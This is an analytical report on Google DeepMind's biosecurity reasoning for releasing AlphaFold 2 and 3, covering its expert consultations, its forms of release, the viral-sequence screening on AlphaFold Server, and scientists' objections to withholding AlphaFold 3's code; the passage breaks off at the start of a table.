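# Google DeepMind's biosecurity reasoning in releasing the AlphaFold models

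## What do the AlphaFold models predict, and how could that matter for biological weapons?

AlphaFold is a family of AI models that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and, since 2024, of the complexes that proteins form with other molecules. Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, developed the models. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Alphabet, helped build AlphaFold 3. Biologists use the predictions widely. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the website of the free AlphaFold Database had drawn more than 4.5 million users by late 2025.

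DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, May 2024) defines biosecurity as protection against high-impact biological risks, whether they arise naturally, by accident or through weapons. Knowing a protein's shape helps people develop vaccines and drugs, but it might also help someone trying to make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. DeepMind consulted outside experts about that possibility, then released AlphaFold 2 openly and at first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website. Judging those choices requires knowing what the models compute and what each form of release makes available.

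### Proteins and their shapes

Proteins do most of the work in a living cell. Each one is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that the cell joins in the order its DNA specifies. Biologists call this order the protein's sequence. The chain then folds by itself into a complicated shape. Physics determines the shape, but there are too many possible folds for even a supercomputer to find the right one by trying combinations (Kahn, 2021, *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind's A.I. reveals secret building blocks*, Fortune).

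Shape matters because much of what a protein does depends on which other molecules fit against it. An enzyme, for instance, holds the molecule it acts on in its active site. According to Griffin and colleagues, biologists usually work with a structure by locating such a site, or the place where a receptor binds its partner, and planning laboratory experiments around it.

For decades, the dependable way to find a protein's structure was to measure it. In X-ray crystallography, researchers get the protein to form a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. A single structure can take months or years of this work, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold 2. Reading a protein's sequence is far quicker, and when that paper appeared,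 biologists knew billions of sequences but the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins.

### What AlphaFold 2 takes in and gives out

The user supplies a protein's amino acid sequence, and the software searches databases for related proteins from other organisms and aligns their sequences with it. The alignment contains information about the protein's shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves. The model can also use the structure of a similar protein if someone has already measured it. It outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom in the protein heavier than hydrogen. The computation takes about a minute on a graphics processor for a chain of 384 amino acids.

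AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each amino acid along with the coordinates. The score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how closely the distances between neighbouring atoms would agree with a measured structure. A single predicted protein can therefore have a reliable core and a tail that is too uncertain to rely on. When DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2 on the human proteins, 36% of the output had very high confidence and 58% had at least fair confidence, Kahn reported in 2021. Much of the rest may have no fixed shape. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, pointed to estimates that about 40% of human proteins are "disordered", with no inherent structure in isolation.

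The evidence for the model's accuracy came from a blind test. Every two years the organisers of a competition called CASP give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet made public. Jumper and colleagues report that in the 2020 round AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The model's accuracy fell when the search found fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it was much less accurate on proteins that owe their shape mainly to contact with other kinds of chain.

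### What AlphaFold 3 adds

Proteins rarely act alone, and AlphaFold 3 can predict how they bind to DNA or drugs, which AlphaFold 2 could not. Users list the components of a complex, which may include proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, and the model predicts how they fit together. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which is related to the one behind AI image generators. The model starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step until a structure remains. It sometimes predicts ordered structure in regions that have none, though it usually marks these with very low confidence.

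The company's May 2024 test figures showed a large improvement at the time. Kahn (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* that AlphaFold 3 accurately predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52% for the best earlier software, and that the figures for DNA were 65% against 28%. For small molecules, Abramson and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position, using a benchmark of 428 structures. For DNA, they scored how well the distances across the contact matched the experiment and took the mean, so the 65% is closer to an average score than to a share of correct predictions. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University who was not involved in the work, cautioned in Quanta Magazine's *New AI Tools Predict How Life's Building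 Blocks Assemble* that the test data were limited and not very challenging.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts static structures of molecules that move. The human protein cereblon is open when alone and closed when a drug-like molecule binds it, but the model predicted the closed form in both cases.

Later systems have surpassed the 2024 figures. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced an in-house system with more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of proteins with small molecules. A few months later, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported on an open-source atlas of proteins predicted by a different tool, ESMFold2. Any judgement of how much AlphaFold 3 added to what people could already do therefore applies only to May 2024.

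### Measured structures and predicted ones

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1971, holds the structures that experimenters have measured. Griffin and colleagues compared its roughly 200,000 entries with the 200 million predictions in the AlphaFold Database, a thousand times as many. The archive has since grown, passing 250,000 entries in March 2026, according to wwPDB (2026), the partnership that runs it. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which runs the AlphaFold Database with DeepMind, listed over 260 million predictions on its *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* page in September 2026.

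The comparison makes the predictions look somewhat better than they are. An entry in the archive records a measurement, often of several molecules together, whereas each of the original 200 million predictions covers a single protein chain, with confidence that varies along its length. But the database covers many more proteins, so biologists studying an obscure one now usually find a good first guess where they used to find nothing.

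The AlphaFold Database at first left out viral proteins. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* recounts that several academic groups predicted these structures themselves to fill the gap. One collection holds more than 351,000 viral structures and another over 85,000. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* reports that the database later added both, and since September 2026 a "Pandemic Preparedness" portal has gathered its viral predictions in one place. Whatever the reason for the omission, it did not keep such predictions out of circulation for long once other people could run the software.

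### Three forms of release, and what the developer keeps

DeepMind has released AlphaFold as open code and weights, as a hosted server, and as a database of finished predictions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the code cannot predict anything without them.

Open release of code and weights gives up the most control. After July 2021 anyone with basic programming skills could download AlphaFold 2 and run it. DeepMind cannot recall those copies or see what users compute with them. It can attach a licence, but that won't stop someone who is willing to break it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Kahn in 2021 that the company had first considered offering only an interface to which researchers would submit sequences.

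AlphaFold Server is that kind of interface. Users send in a request and get a predicted structure back, while the model stays on Google's machines. The host can refuse particular inputs, cap the size of a job, change the terms or shut down the service. From the start, DeepMind blocked a small number of viral protein sequences as an experiment in screening. It cannot take back predictions that users have already saved.

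The developer of a database decides in advance which proteins to include. Users cannot submit their own sequences, so they cannot use it to get predictions for proteins they have altered or invented. The operators offer the whole collection for bulk download, under a licence that allows any use with attribution. They can correct or delete an entry on the site, but that would not change copies people have already downloaded.

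AlphaFold 3 has moved between these forms. Its code has been public since November 2024, but Google gives the weights only to non-commercial applicants it approves "at Google's sole discretion", according to its *AlphaFold 3* request form. Boston University tells its researchers that successful applicants receive a link to download the weights. Google can therefore choose who gets a copy and forbid them to share it, but after the download it relies on them to follow the terms.

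The main dates are these:

- **2020:** DeepMind begins to examine what its protein research could mean for biosecurity. On 30 November it announces AlphaFold 2's result in the blind test.
- **July 2021:** DeepMind publishes the AlphaFold 2 paper and code. A week later it opens the database with about 350,000 structures, which Hassabis, in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*, calls a "protein almanac of the world" in the making.
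- **July 2022:** The database expands to more than 200 million predictions, covering nearly every protein then catalogued.
- **8 May 2024:** DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs publish the AlphaFold 3 paper and open the server, but withhold the code, to the anger of many scientists.
- **11 November 2024:** DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3's code, with the weights on request, for non-commercial use.

### Predicting a structure and designing a molecule

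A structure predictor computes the shape of a molecule the user specifies, while a design tool proposes a new molecule to match a shape or function the user specifies. RoseTTAFold Diffusion, from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, is a design tool and can produce proteins that do not exist in nature. AlphaFold 3 also uses diffusion, but it generates atom positions for the components the user lists and does not propose new ones.

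Griffin and colleagues rely on this difference when they write that AlphaFold is not "a biodesign tool", though they acknowledge a "shared intellectual lineage" with such tools. They are right about its inputs and outputs, but in practice predictors are used alongside design tools and make designers faster. Somebody who has drafted a new protein can run its sequence through a predictor to see whether the chain is likely to fold as planned. Hassabis expected in 2021 that the open code would be most useful to researchers who design synthetic proteins, since the database would not contain those proteins.

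### Why anyone worries

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that protein structures help people understand biological processes and intervene in them, for example by developing drugs or making targeted changes to a protein. People could also use the same structures to cause harm. Biosecurity specialists most often worry about design tools, which might one day make it easier to engineer pathogens or toxins that spread more readily or do more damage. Structure prediction is part of this concern because it can support that design work. As of May 2024, Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report of anyone using an AI design model for this purpose, or trying to.

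Several steps separate a predicted structure from a physical agent, and AlphaFold performs none of them. It does not choose a molecule to study or propose a change to one. Its predicted coordinates do not show what a molecule would do inside a living body, where many molecules move and interact at once. Kahn noted in 2024 that any molecule would still have to be made in a laboratory, which takes specialised knowledge; even using the model well requires a fairly good understanding of biology. Testing whether the molecule behaves as intended also requires laboratory work.

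These missing steps limit what the model could contribute to a weapon, but it could still contribute something. AlphaFold computes in minutes what would take months to measure, which is most useful to people who can already do the other steps. If the model helps anyone towards a weapon, it is more likely to be a trained group with a laboratory than a novice with only a computer.

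## What did DeepMind's consultations conclude, and does the reasoning hold?

DeepMind asked outside experts about misuse before it released AlphaFold 2 and again before AlphaFold 3. Both times it concluded that the model would add little to the danger from biological weapons. That reasoning holds up fairly well for these two models, mainly because someone with a predicted structure would still have to do much of the work of making a weapon. But the same reasoning is a poor rule for a long series of releases, and DeepMind has published too little for outsiders to check how it weighed the risks.

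### The advice on AlphaFold 2

*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) gives DeepMind's account of the first consultation. While preparing for the 2020 blind test, the company saw that AlphaFold 2 might solve the prediction problem. It also saw that it lacked strong expertise in many of the questions this would raise, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

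DeepMind was cautious at first, worrying about accidents as well as deliberate harm, and about how the model might interact with other technologies, including future ones. The discussions persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because many practical barriers would remain, though future advances would need careful evaluation. Many of the experts also argued strongly for free and widespread access, since so many fields of science could use the model.

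The experts clearly changed the release on one point, though it concerned good science more than weapons. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions. The experts advised keeping them and labelling them well, so that biologists could tell when to trust a prediction and when to use another method.

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee then endorsed the release plan, including the open-source code, the free database and partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases. The committee met every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, engineers, ethicists and specialists in safety, security and policy.

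In July 2022, Demis Hassabis said the assessment had found that "the benefits far outweigh any risks", according to TIME's *Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution*. He added that DeepMind had made some adjustments in response, to be "careful" with viral proteins. A spokesperson later told TIME that DeepMind had excluded viral proteins for technical reasons.

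These explanations are hard to reconcile. If the omission was a precaution, DeepMind considered one class of structures risky enough to withhold, which was an exception to its general finding. The technical explanation is also plausible. Lytras, Ghafari and Grove (2026), in *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses in the Era of AI*, note that viral protein structures can be difficult to predict, often because too few related sequences are available, though AlphaFold 2 performs well on many viral proteins. DeepMind's public statements do not establish the real reason.

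### Seven measures for AlphaFold 3

By May 2024 the process had become more formal. Griffin and colleagues list seven measures in the paper that DeepMind published on the day it announced AlphaFold 3:

- **Research.** DeepMind studied, internally and with partners, how AI biology tools might develop and how people might use them.
- **Ethics and safety assessment.** A responsibility team worked with the AlphaFold team and outside experts to identify risks and benefits and to judge their likelihood and impact. The company's Responsibility & Safety Council reviewed the result.
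- **Expert consultation.** DeepMind consulted more than 50 people, in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security.
- **Technical grounding.** It compared AlphaFold 3 with other resources, including the Protein Data Bank, which already holds structures from viruses and other pathogens, and other available AI biology tools.
- **Security.** It trained the model, and stores and serves it, on Google's own infrastructure.
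- **Beneficial uses.** It tracked how scientists use AlphaFold and helped EMBL-EBI create a free course, which had reached more than 10,000 people.
- **Outside engagement.** It worked with government bodies and with industry and civil society groups on biosecurity practice.

Only the first four help to estimate how dangerous the model is. Security protects the weights from theft, and the course and the policy work may do good without showing how risky release is. The figure of 50 covers the whole life of the AlphaFold project, so it probably includes the 30 or so people from the first round. Griffin and colleagues do not specify how many of the 50 considered AlphaFold 3.

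They conclude that DeepMind could release AlphaFold 3 safely and that it brought no "material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure prediction tools.

### The argument as premises

Neither of DeepMind's documents sets out the reasoning as a formal argument, but between them they supply these premises:

1. **Barriers:** Making and using a biological weapon involves many practical difficulties that a predicted structure does not remove.
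2. **No design:** AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules and does not design new ones.
3. **Comparable tools:** Other predictors and public structures already offer much of what a malicious user could get from AlphaFold.
4. **Benefits:** The model greatly helps biology and medicine.

The Barriers, No design and Comparable tools arguments support the claim that the marginal risk is negligible. The Benefits argument has no bearing on that claim, but supports John Jumper's 2024 claim to Kahn that the benefits far outweigh whatever marginal risk AlphaFold 3 might present.

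Different evidence would refute these claims, though people tend to conflate them. If somebody showed that AlphaFold 3 gives real help to a weapons programme, the marginal risk would not be negligible, but Jumper could still be right that the benefits are larger. Supporting his claim requires an estimate of both the benefits and the risks, including the harm from a rare catastrophe, and DeepMind has published no such estimate. If the marginal risk is negligible, that estimate is unnecessary, because even a modestly useful tool is worth releasing.

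### Do the practical barriers hold?

Critics of open release accept much of this premise. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that manufacturing and delivering harmful agents involves significant technical difficulties. They expect misuse to come first from capable, well-funded groups, such as state weapons programmes, or from existing research facilities.

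They object that accurate prediction lowers one of the barriers. Researchers who can trust a prediction need less time, money and expertise for laboratory testing. Drug developers want the tools for this reason, and a weapons programme would benefit in the same way. A programme that can already produce and deliver an agent also has fewer barriers left.

The best reply is that such a programme needs AlphaFold least, because it has laboratories and can measure the structures it cares about. The model would save it time without giving it a new ability. Griffin and colleagues report that other practitioners regard approaches without AI, such as using toxins that are easier to obtain, as much more tractable. On this view, AlphaFold would save even a trained group with a laboratory only a modest amount of time. That seems right for AlphaFold 2 and 3 on their own.

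It is less clear that the reasoning holds for AlphaFold in combination with other systems. Moulange and colleagues expected newer tools to become easier to use and to link together, and language models to reduce the technical barriers further. Griffin and colleagues list evaluating "suites" of biotechnologies, rather than single ones, as future work. So DeepMind knew in 2024 that its assessment had this gap. The barriers may well have been high enough at the time, but someone would have to check them again whenever another part of the work became easier.

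### Is AlphaFold a design tool?

Moulange and colleagues count AlphaFold 2 as a biological design tool under Sandbrink's (2023) definition, which covers systems trained on biological data that "can help design new proteins or other biological agents". DeepMind concedes only that AlphaFold 2 shares a lineage with such tools.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "help". DeepMind is right if a design tool has to propose new molecules itself, but a tool that only checks a designer's drafts still meets Sandbrink's definition. How dangerous the model is doesn't depend on whether it is called a design tool.

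Moulange and colleagues distinguish the risk from predictive accuracy, which speeds up biological engineering, from the risk from the ability to generate new designs, which might produce agents worse than any known today. AlphaFold has only predictive accuracy. DeepMind can fairly reply that AlphaFold therefore lacks the more alarming property, and that rules written for generative tools would burden it needlessly. Moulange and colleagues themselves warn against disproportionate burdens on tools that pose little risk of misuse. AlphaFold's inability to generate designs justifies a lower estimate of its risk, but DeepMind still has to account for the risk that its accuracy adds.

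### Comparable to what?

The comparison with existing tools is awkward for AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented as a great advance. Kahn reported that, among other gains, it accurately predicted 62% of interactions between proteins, more than double AlphaFold 2's rate. On the day of the launch, DeepMind also wrote that the model did not materially raise the risk above that from other available predictors.

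Both statements can be true, because much better predictions add little danger if a lack of good predictions was never what held weapon makers back. But then the conclusion depends almost entirely on the practical barriers, and the existence of weaker tools adds little support. Griffin and colleagues do not name the AI tools they compared with AlphaFold 3 or report how the risks compared.

The comparison with the Protein Data Bank is easier to assess. Lytras and colleagues count about 34,000 viral structures in it, so a great deal was public before any AlphaFold release. Around a quarter of those structures come from two viruses, SARS-CoV-2 and HIV-1, which means the archive covers some pathogens far better than others.

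A deeper problem is that the baseline moves, because each release becomes part of what is "readily available" when the next one is reviewed. For example, if a hypothetical company made ten releases and each raised the existing level of risk by 3%, together they would raise it by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). If the company refused only releases that added 10% or more, it would approve all ten, even though the total increase would pass 10% at the fourth.

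DeepMind's own releases also raise the baseline for assessing new predictors. By 2024 that baseline included AlphaFold 2, and today it can include AlphaFold 3 and other groups' open reproductions of it.

Viral proteins show how quickly this can happen. After the AlphaFold Database left them out, outside groups produced about 4.4 million viral predictions in a single year, according to Lytras and colleagues. EMBL-EBI accepts outside datasets into the database only if their makers used AlphaFold 2, so the viral structures added since then came from the model DeepMind had released.

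A defender of DeepMind could reply that a developer controls only what it does next. If an equally good tool is already public, withholding another one hinders scientists without preventing misuse, so the latest tools are the right baseline. The defender could add that 34% of a tiny risk is still tiny, and that vaccine researchers get the same tools.

Comparing a new model with existing tools works well when other people built those tools, but less well when the developer did, because it could have foreseen that each release would make the next one look harmless. A company could address this by also comparing the model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the day before AlphaFold 2 came out, and reporting both results. The second comparison would show whether small increases in risk were adding up. Griffin and colleagues report only the conclusion of a comparison with current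 tools.

### How much do the benefits settle?

The benefits are real but hard to total. Matthew Higgins's team at Oxford used AlphaFold to help determine the first full-length structure of a malaria protein that is a leading vaccine candidate. Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year. Higgins told reporters in 2022 that the clearer picture of the protein had let the team begin testing new vaccines. According to AI News (2026), DeepMind says more than 10,000 publications on infectious disease referenced AlphaFold over five years. A paper can cite a tool without depending on it, so this count is better evidence of wide use than of lives saved.

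A harder objection is that DeepMind should measure AlphaFold 3's risks and benefits against the same baseline. If comparable tools make its additional risk negligible, they should also shrink its additional benefit.

The same gain in accuracy can help medicine a lot and weapon makers very little. A vaccine researcher may be stuck for years without a protein structure, as Higgins was, while a weapon maker mostly faces other practical barriers.

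Ewan Birney, the director of EMBL-EBI, told TIME that scientists at large could use the technology to design antidotes and vaccines, while the dangerous users would probably be "a very small handful". Their small number is only weak reassurance, because one successful attack could do enormous harm and a later vaccine could not help people the attack had already killed. Jumper's claim is convincing only if the technology also gives that handful little help, so his claim depends on the barriers almost as much as the negligible-risk claim does.

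### What outsiders can check

Neither the 2022 account nor the 2024 paper names the experts DeepMind consulted, and neither records a disagreement among them. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe "consistent themes", which could mean that the experts nearly all agreed or that the summary left out dissent. DeepMind does not appear to have published its ethics and safety assessment for AlphaFold 3 either. Outsiders therefore can't see how likely or severe DeepMind judged each risk to be, or how large an uplift it would have counted as "material".

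Outsiders can check the technical claims by testing what AlphaFold predicts, looking up what the Protein Data Bank contains and trying the other predictors. In 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse of AlphaFold. That is mildly reassuring, but misuse of a downloaded copy could have escaped DeepMind's notice.

There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. Advisers on national security may speak more freely if nobody will quote them, and a detailed list of feared misuses could itself be a hazard. DeepMind could still publish the number of dissenters, the questions it asked and its threshold for refusing a release. It has explained more than many developers do, though. In 2023, Moulange and colleagues proposed, among other measures, a norm of "impact statements" in which developers explain why a release does not present a significant risk, and the AlphaFold 3 paper comes close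 to being one.

### The trial block on viral sequences

DeepMind did not think AlphaFold 3 itself required the block on a few viral sequences in AlphaFold Server. Griffin and colleagues describe the block as a test for future, more powerful models. They wanted to learn how well screening works and to refuse few legitimate requests. Companies that make DNA to order already screen their customers' requests, which DeepMind saw as a related but distinct problem.

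The block seems to have lasted. EMBL-EBI's *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server* says that a job may fail if a sequence closely resembles one from a viral pathogen on a restricted list. Failures of every kind, including technical ones, make up less than 0.1% of submissions, so the block can't be much of a burden on science as a whole, though a few virologists may feel it more. The figure does not show whether the block has ever prevented harm.

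Griffin and colleagues hoped to share lessons from the trial, and its stated purpose was to inform other developers. Unfortunately, DeepMind does not appear to have published any results, such as the number of blocked requests or the rate of false positives.

It is also unclear whether the safeguard extends beyond the server. Google mentions no sequence filter in its main instructions for the downloadable AlphaFold 3. On the first page of the request form for the weights, Google asks for the applicant's name, country and non-commercial organisation, but does not ask about biosecurity. It puts a unique identifier in each applicant's copy and may keep records to investigate breaches of the terms.

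### From open release to trusted partners

In July 2026, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described a more selective approach. Their *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) sets out a programme to prevent misuse of AI, detect outbreaks sooner and respond to them faster. They are making AI models and agents available to "trusted partners", and researchers DeepMind trusts can use its latest systems to design vaccines and other countermeasures. The programme had advanced more than 15 partnerships in a year. AI News lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the UK AI Security Institute among the collaborators. Livermore plans to use AlphaFold 3 in designing antibodies that work against a broad range of viruses.

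Part of the programme deals with the barriers DeepMind relied on earlier. According to AI News, the company acknowledges that AI-assisted design is weakening the screening of DNA orders, and that combining Gemini, its general-purpose model, with specialised biology models will make Gemini more capable in biology. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, September 2026) introduced watermarking methods for synthetic biology. The companies had suggested in July that such watermarks could help DNA suppliers screen for risky AI-generated sequences.

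In 2021, many of the experts argued that AlphaFold would do most good if everyone could use it, and DeepMind released it on that basis. The company now chooses who may use its newest systems. This is a substantial change, but the earlier reasoning allowed for it. Experts in the first consultation asked for careful evaluation of future advances, and Hassabis told TIME in 2022 that risky systems might need other forms of access, "not necessarily open sourcing everything". Isomorphic's drug design engine and general-purpose agents do much more than predict structures, so DeepMind cannot simply reuse the argument it made for AlphaFold. Isomorphic also has commercial reasons to keep its engine to itself.

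DeepMind also hasn't withdrawn its earlier releases. It and EMBL-EBI still offer the AlphaFold Database free for academic and commercial use. AlphaGenome, a newer DeepMind model that helps explain how genomes function, has code under an open licence, and Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* covers access to its weights.

The biggest change is in how the argument treats risk. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July that its models had not reached the critical capability level at which it would refuse to launch them without suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). A model below that level could still be riskier than AlphaFold, so her statement alone does not justify open release. Axios also reported that Google's safety framework treats access for trusted partners as a "low-risk" restricted release. In 2021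 DeepMind judged the model itself to be low-risk and released it to everyone, whereas the 2026 classification depends partly on who gets access.

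## Why was AlphaFold 3 first released without its code, and what did scientists object to?

DeepMind judged AlphaFold 3 safe to release in May 2024 but kept the code and weights to itself. It said it did not want to undercut the commercial work of Isomorphic Labs, which was using the model to look for drugs. There is little evidence that safety was behind the restrictions, although Nature's editor gave that impression by mentioning biosecurity when she defended the journal for publishing the paper. Scientists protested because they wanted to check the paper's claims and build on the work, not because of concerns about weapons.

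### What Nature published

The paper came out on 8 May 2024 with supplementary information that included pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but cannot be run by a computer. Abramson and colleagues included neither working code nor weights, so other scientists could try the model only through AlphaFold Server, and only for non-commercial work.

Each user of the server could make 10 predictions a day. Users had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not enter new drug candidates. DeepMind soon raised the daily limit to 20, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN, and *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* reports a limit of 30 by July 2025. The list of small molecules is still restricted.

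Google's launch announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*, described the model as 50% more accurate than the best traditional methods on PoseBusters, a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules. The server's limits prevented outsiders from rerunning that test. Even if the server had accepted every molecule in the benchmark, its 428 structures would have taken one user 43 days.

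### What the two sides said about the reason

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, who co-wrote the paper, explained the restrictions to Nature's news team at the launch. He said DeepMind wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

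Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, gave a different kind of answer a few days later in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said Nature accepts that authors cannot always make their code open. She said its editors weigh many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity and the ethical challenges this presents", and then work with the authors on alternatives, such as pseudocode.

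Meanwhile DeepMind's own biosecurity paper, published on the same day as the Nature paper, had concluded that the company could release AlphaFold 3 safely.

These statements are compatible, because Kohli was explaining a company's decision and Skipper was describing a journal's policy. Skipper's editors may have discussed biosecurity in this case, but she did not say how much it influenced their decision.

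Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science who had signed the protest letter, took her to be suggesting that biosecurity was the reason, and objected in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) that DeepMind had never explicitly said so. In the launch announcement, Johnson could find only a loosely relevant line about consulting 50 experts. The announcement may have added to the confusion, because it described the consultations and then the server under a heading about sharing the model "responsibly", but didn't say that the consultations had led to the server.

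Johnson also pointed to AlphaMissense as a precedent. DeepMind published this model, which helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, in September 2023. It released the code but held back parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". So DeepMind had already been willing to say that it was withholding something for safety reasons, and had still let other scientists read the code.

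The restrictions also look commercial, and only the trial block on viral sequences was clearly about biosecurity. A ban on new drug-like molecules protects a company that designs drugs. It would do little to stop someone interested in a protein toxin, since users could enter their own protein sequences. It might have hindered someone modelling a new chemical poison, but Kohli did not offer that as a reason.

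DeepMind also changed its plans within about a week of publication, promising academics the weights in response to a letter that does not mention biosecurity. If the company had withheld the weights for fear of misuse, it would probably have mentioned that fear before agreeing to share them. DeepMind may have worried privately about security, but the commercial explanation accounts for nearly everything it did.

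### What the critics objected to

Ten scientists set out the main complaints in an open letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024). One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal. He asked repeatedly for the code but never got it, and he told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. GEN reported that Nature then published a revised version without letting him review it, although he had contacted the journal several times.

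Nature has no good answer to this complaint, because Dunbrack did not need a public release to review the paper. The editors could have asked DeepMind to let the reviewers run the model in confidence. That would have posed little risk to Isomorphic's business or to biosecurity, since only a few known scientists would have had access.

In their letter, Wankowicz and colleagues also objected that the server would not accept new drug-like molecules, even though predicting how proteins bind to them was one of the paper's central claims. They expected that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. Even then, nobody could be sure that the copy behaved the same way without the original code to compare it with.

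Dunbrack told GEN that the server might suit a cell biologist who is studying one pair of proteins and could enter a few jobs by hand. People who develop new methods need to run far more jobs. After DeepMind open-sourced AlphaFold 2, outside researchers built simpler servers, ran predictions in bulk and adapted the software to particular kinds of protein, none of which DeepMind had offered directly.

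Mohammed AlQuraishi, the Columbia University biologist who had questioned AlphaFold 3's test data, wanted the weights to study how the model works. His group had already built OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other scientists can retrain. In one experiment, the group trained it only on alpha helices, the coiled stretches found in many proteins, and it could still predict the rough geometry of beta sheets, which are flat. AlQuraishi concluded that the system works well on shapes it was not trained on.

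Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist who co-wrote the letter, is less impressed. She told Science News, in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, that AlphaFold 2 memorises structures and uses them to predict similar proteins. Scientists can settle a disagreement like this only if they can retrain the model and see what changes. Johnson thought outside scrutiny would also help security, since it might uncover dangers nobody had noticed yet.

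Many critics were angrier with Nature than with DeepMind. Under the journal's policy, authors should make their code promptly available to readers, but its editors make the final decision. AlQuraishi complained of a "double standard" in requiring code from academics but not from a company. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford University, accepted that companies don't have to open their products to anyone, but he called what Nature had published "an advertisement and at best a white paper".

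The letter had more than 500 signatures by the time DeepMind responded, over 650 by 16 May, and more than 1,000 by the end of the month. The signatories included employees of Moderna, GSK and Genentech, whose companies could not use the server for their own drug research.

### Was a limited paper better than none?

Nature replied on 22 May with an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024). It argued that companies fund most of the world's research and that much of this work never reaches a peer-reviewed journal. Nature therefore wanted to work with the private sector and encourage company scientists to submit their results. The editorial presented peer-reviewed publication as a way to promote verification and reproducibility. Johnson replied that he could not see how anyone would verify research without the tools to do so.

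Some readers thought the protest was ungrateful. One commented on Retraction Watch's report that Google could have kept everything secret or charged for each prediction. A dozen students making 20 predictions a day each could produce about 7,000 structures a month. If the server's terms allow this, it is a fair answer to the complaint about volume, but it does not help anyone who wants to test a new drug molecule.

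DeepMind could also have announced its results without Nature. The scientists who wrote the letter thought the paper's level of disclosure suited a company website, and Johnson suggested a preprint, which scientists post without peer review. Nature provided some peer review and, if Skipper's account of its usual practice applies here, helped get the pseudocode published.

AlQuraishi's group used the pseudocode to start reproducing the model months before DeepMind released any code. Isomorphic announced its later drug-design system, IsoDDE, in February 2026 in a 27-page technical report that gives very little information on how to get similar results, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Other scientists learned much more from the AlphaFold 3 paper, despite its gaps, than from the IsoDDE report.

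Nature was probably right that a limited paper was better than none, but it could have asked for more. DeepMind agreed to release the weights within days of a public complaint, so it might well have agreed during review.

### The November 2024 release and the current terms

Kohli and Max Jaderberg, then Isomorphic's chief AI officer, made the promise on X, saying they were working on releasing the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Johnson worried that a social media post was not binding. But DeepMind kept its word and released the model on 11 November 2024.

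At that point, according to a Nature report excerpted by Human Progress, anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request. Researchers with the weights could now test drug-like molecules, and without a daily limit. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), a note added to the paper, describes the release as "inference code", the software that runs a trained model. Anyone who wanted to train a new version still had to write or find the training software.

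Google has since relaxed the terms for the code but not for the weights:

| | May 2024 | November 2024 | Mid-2026 |
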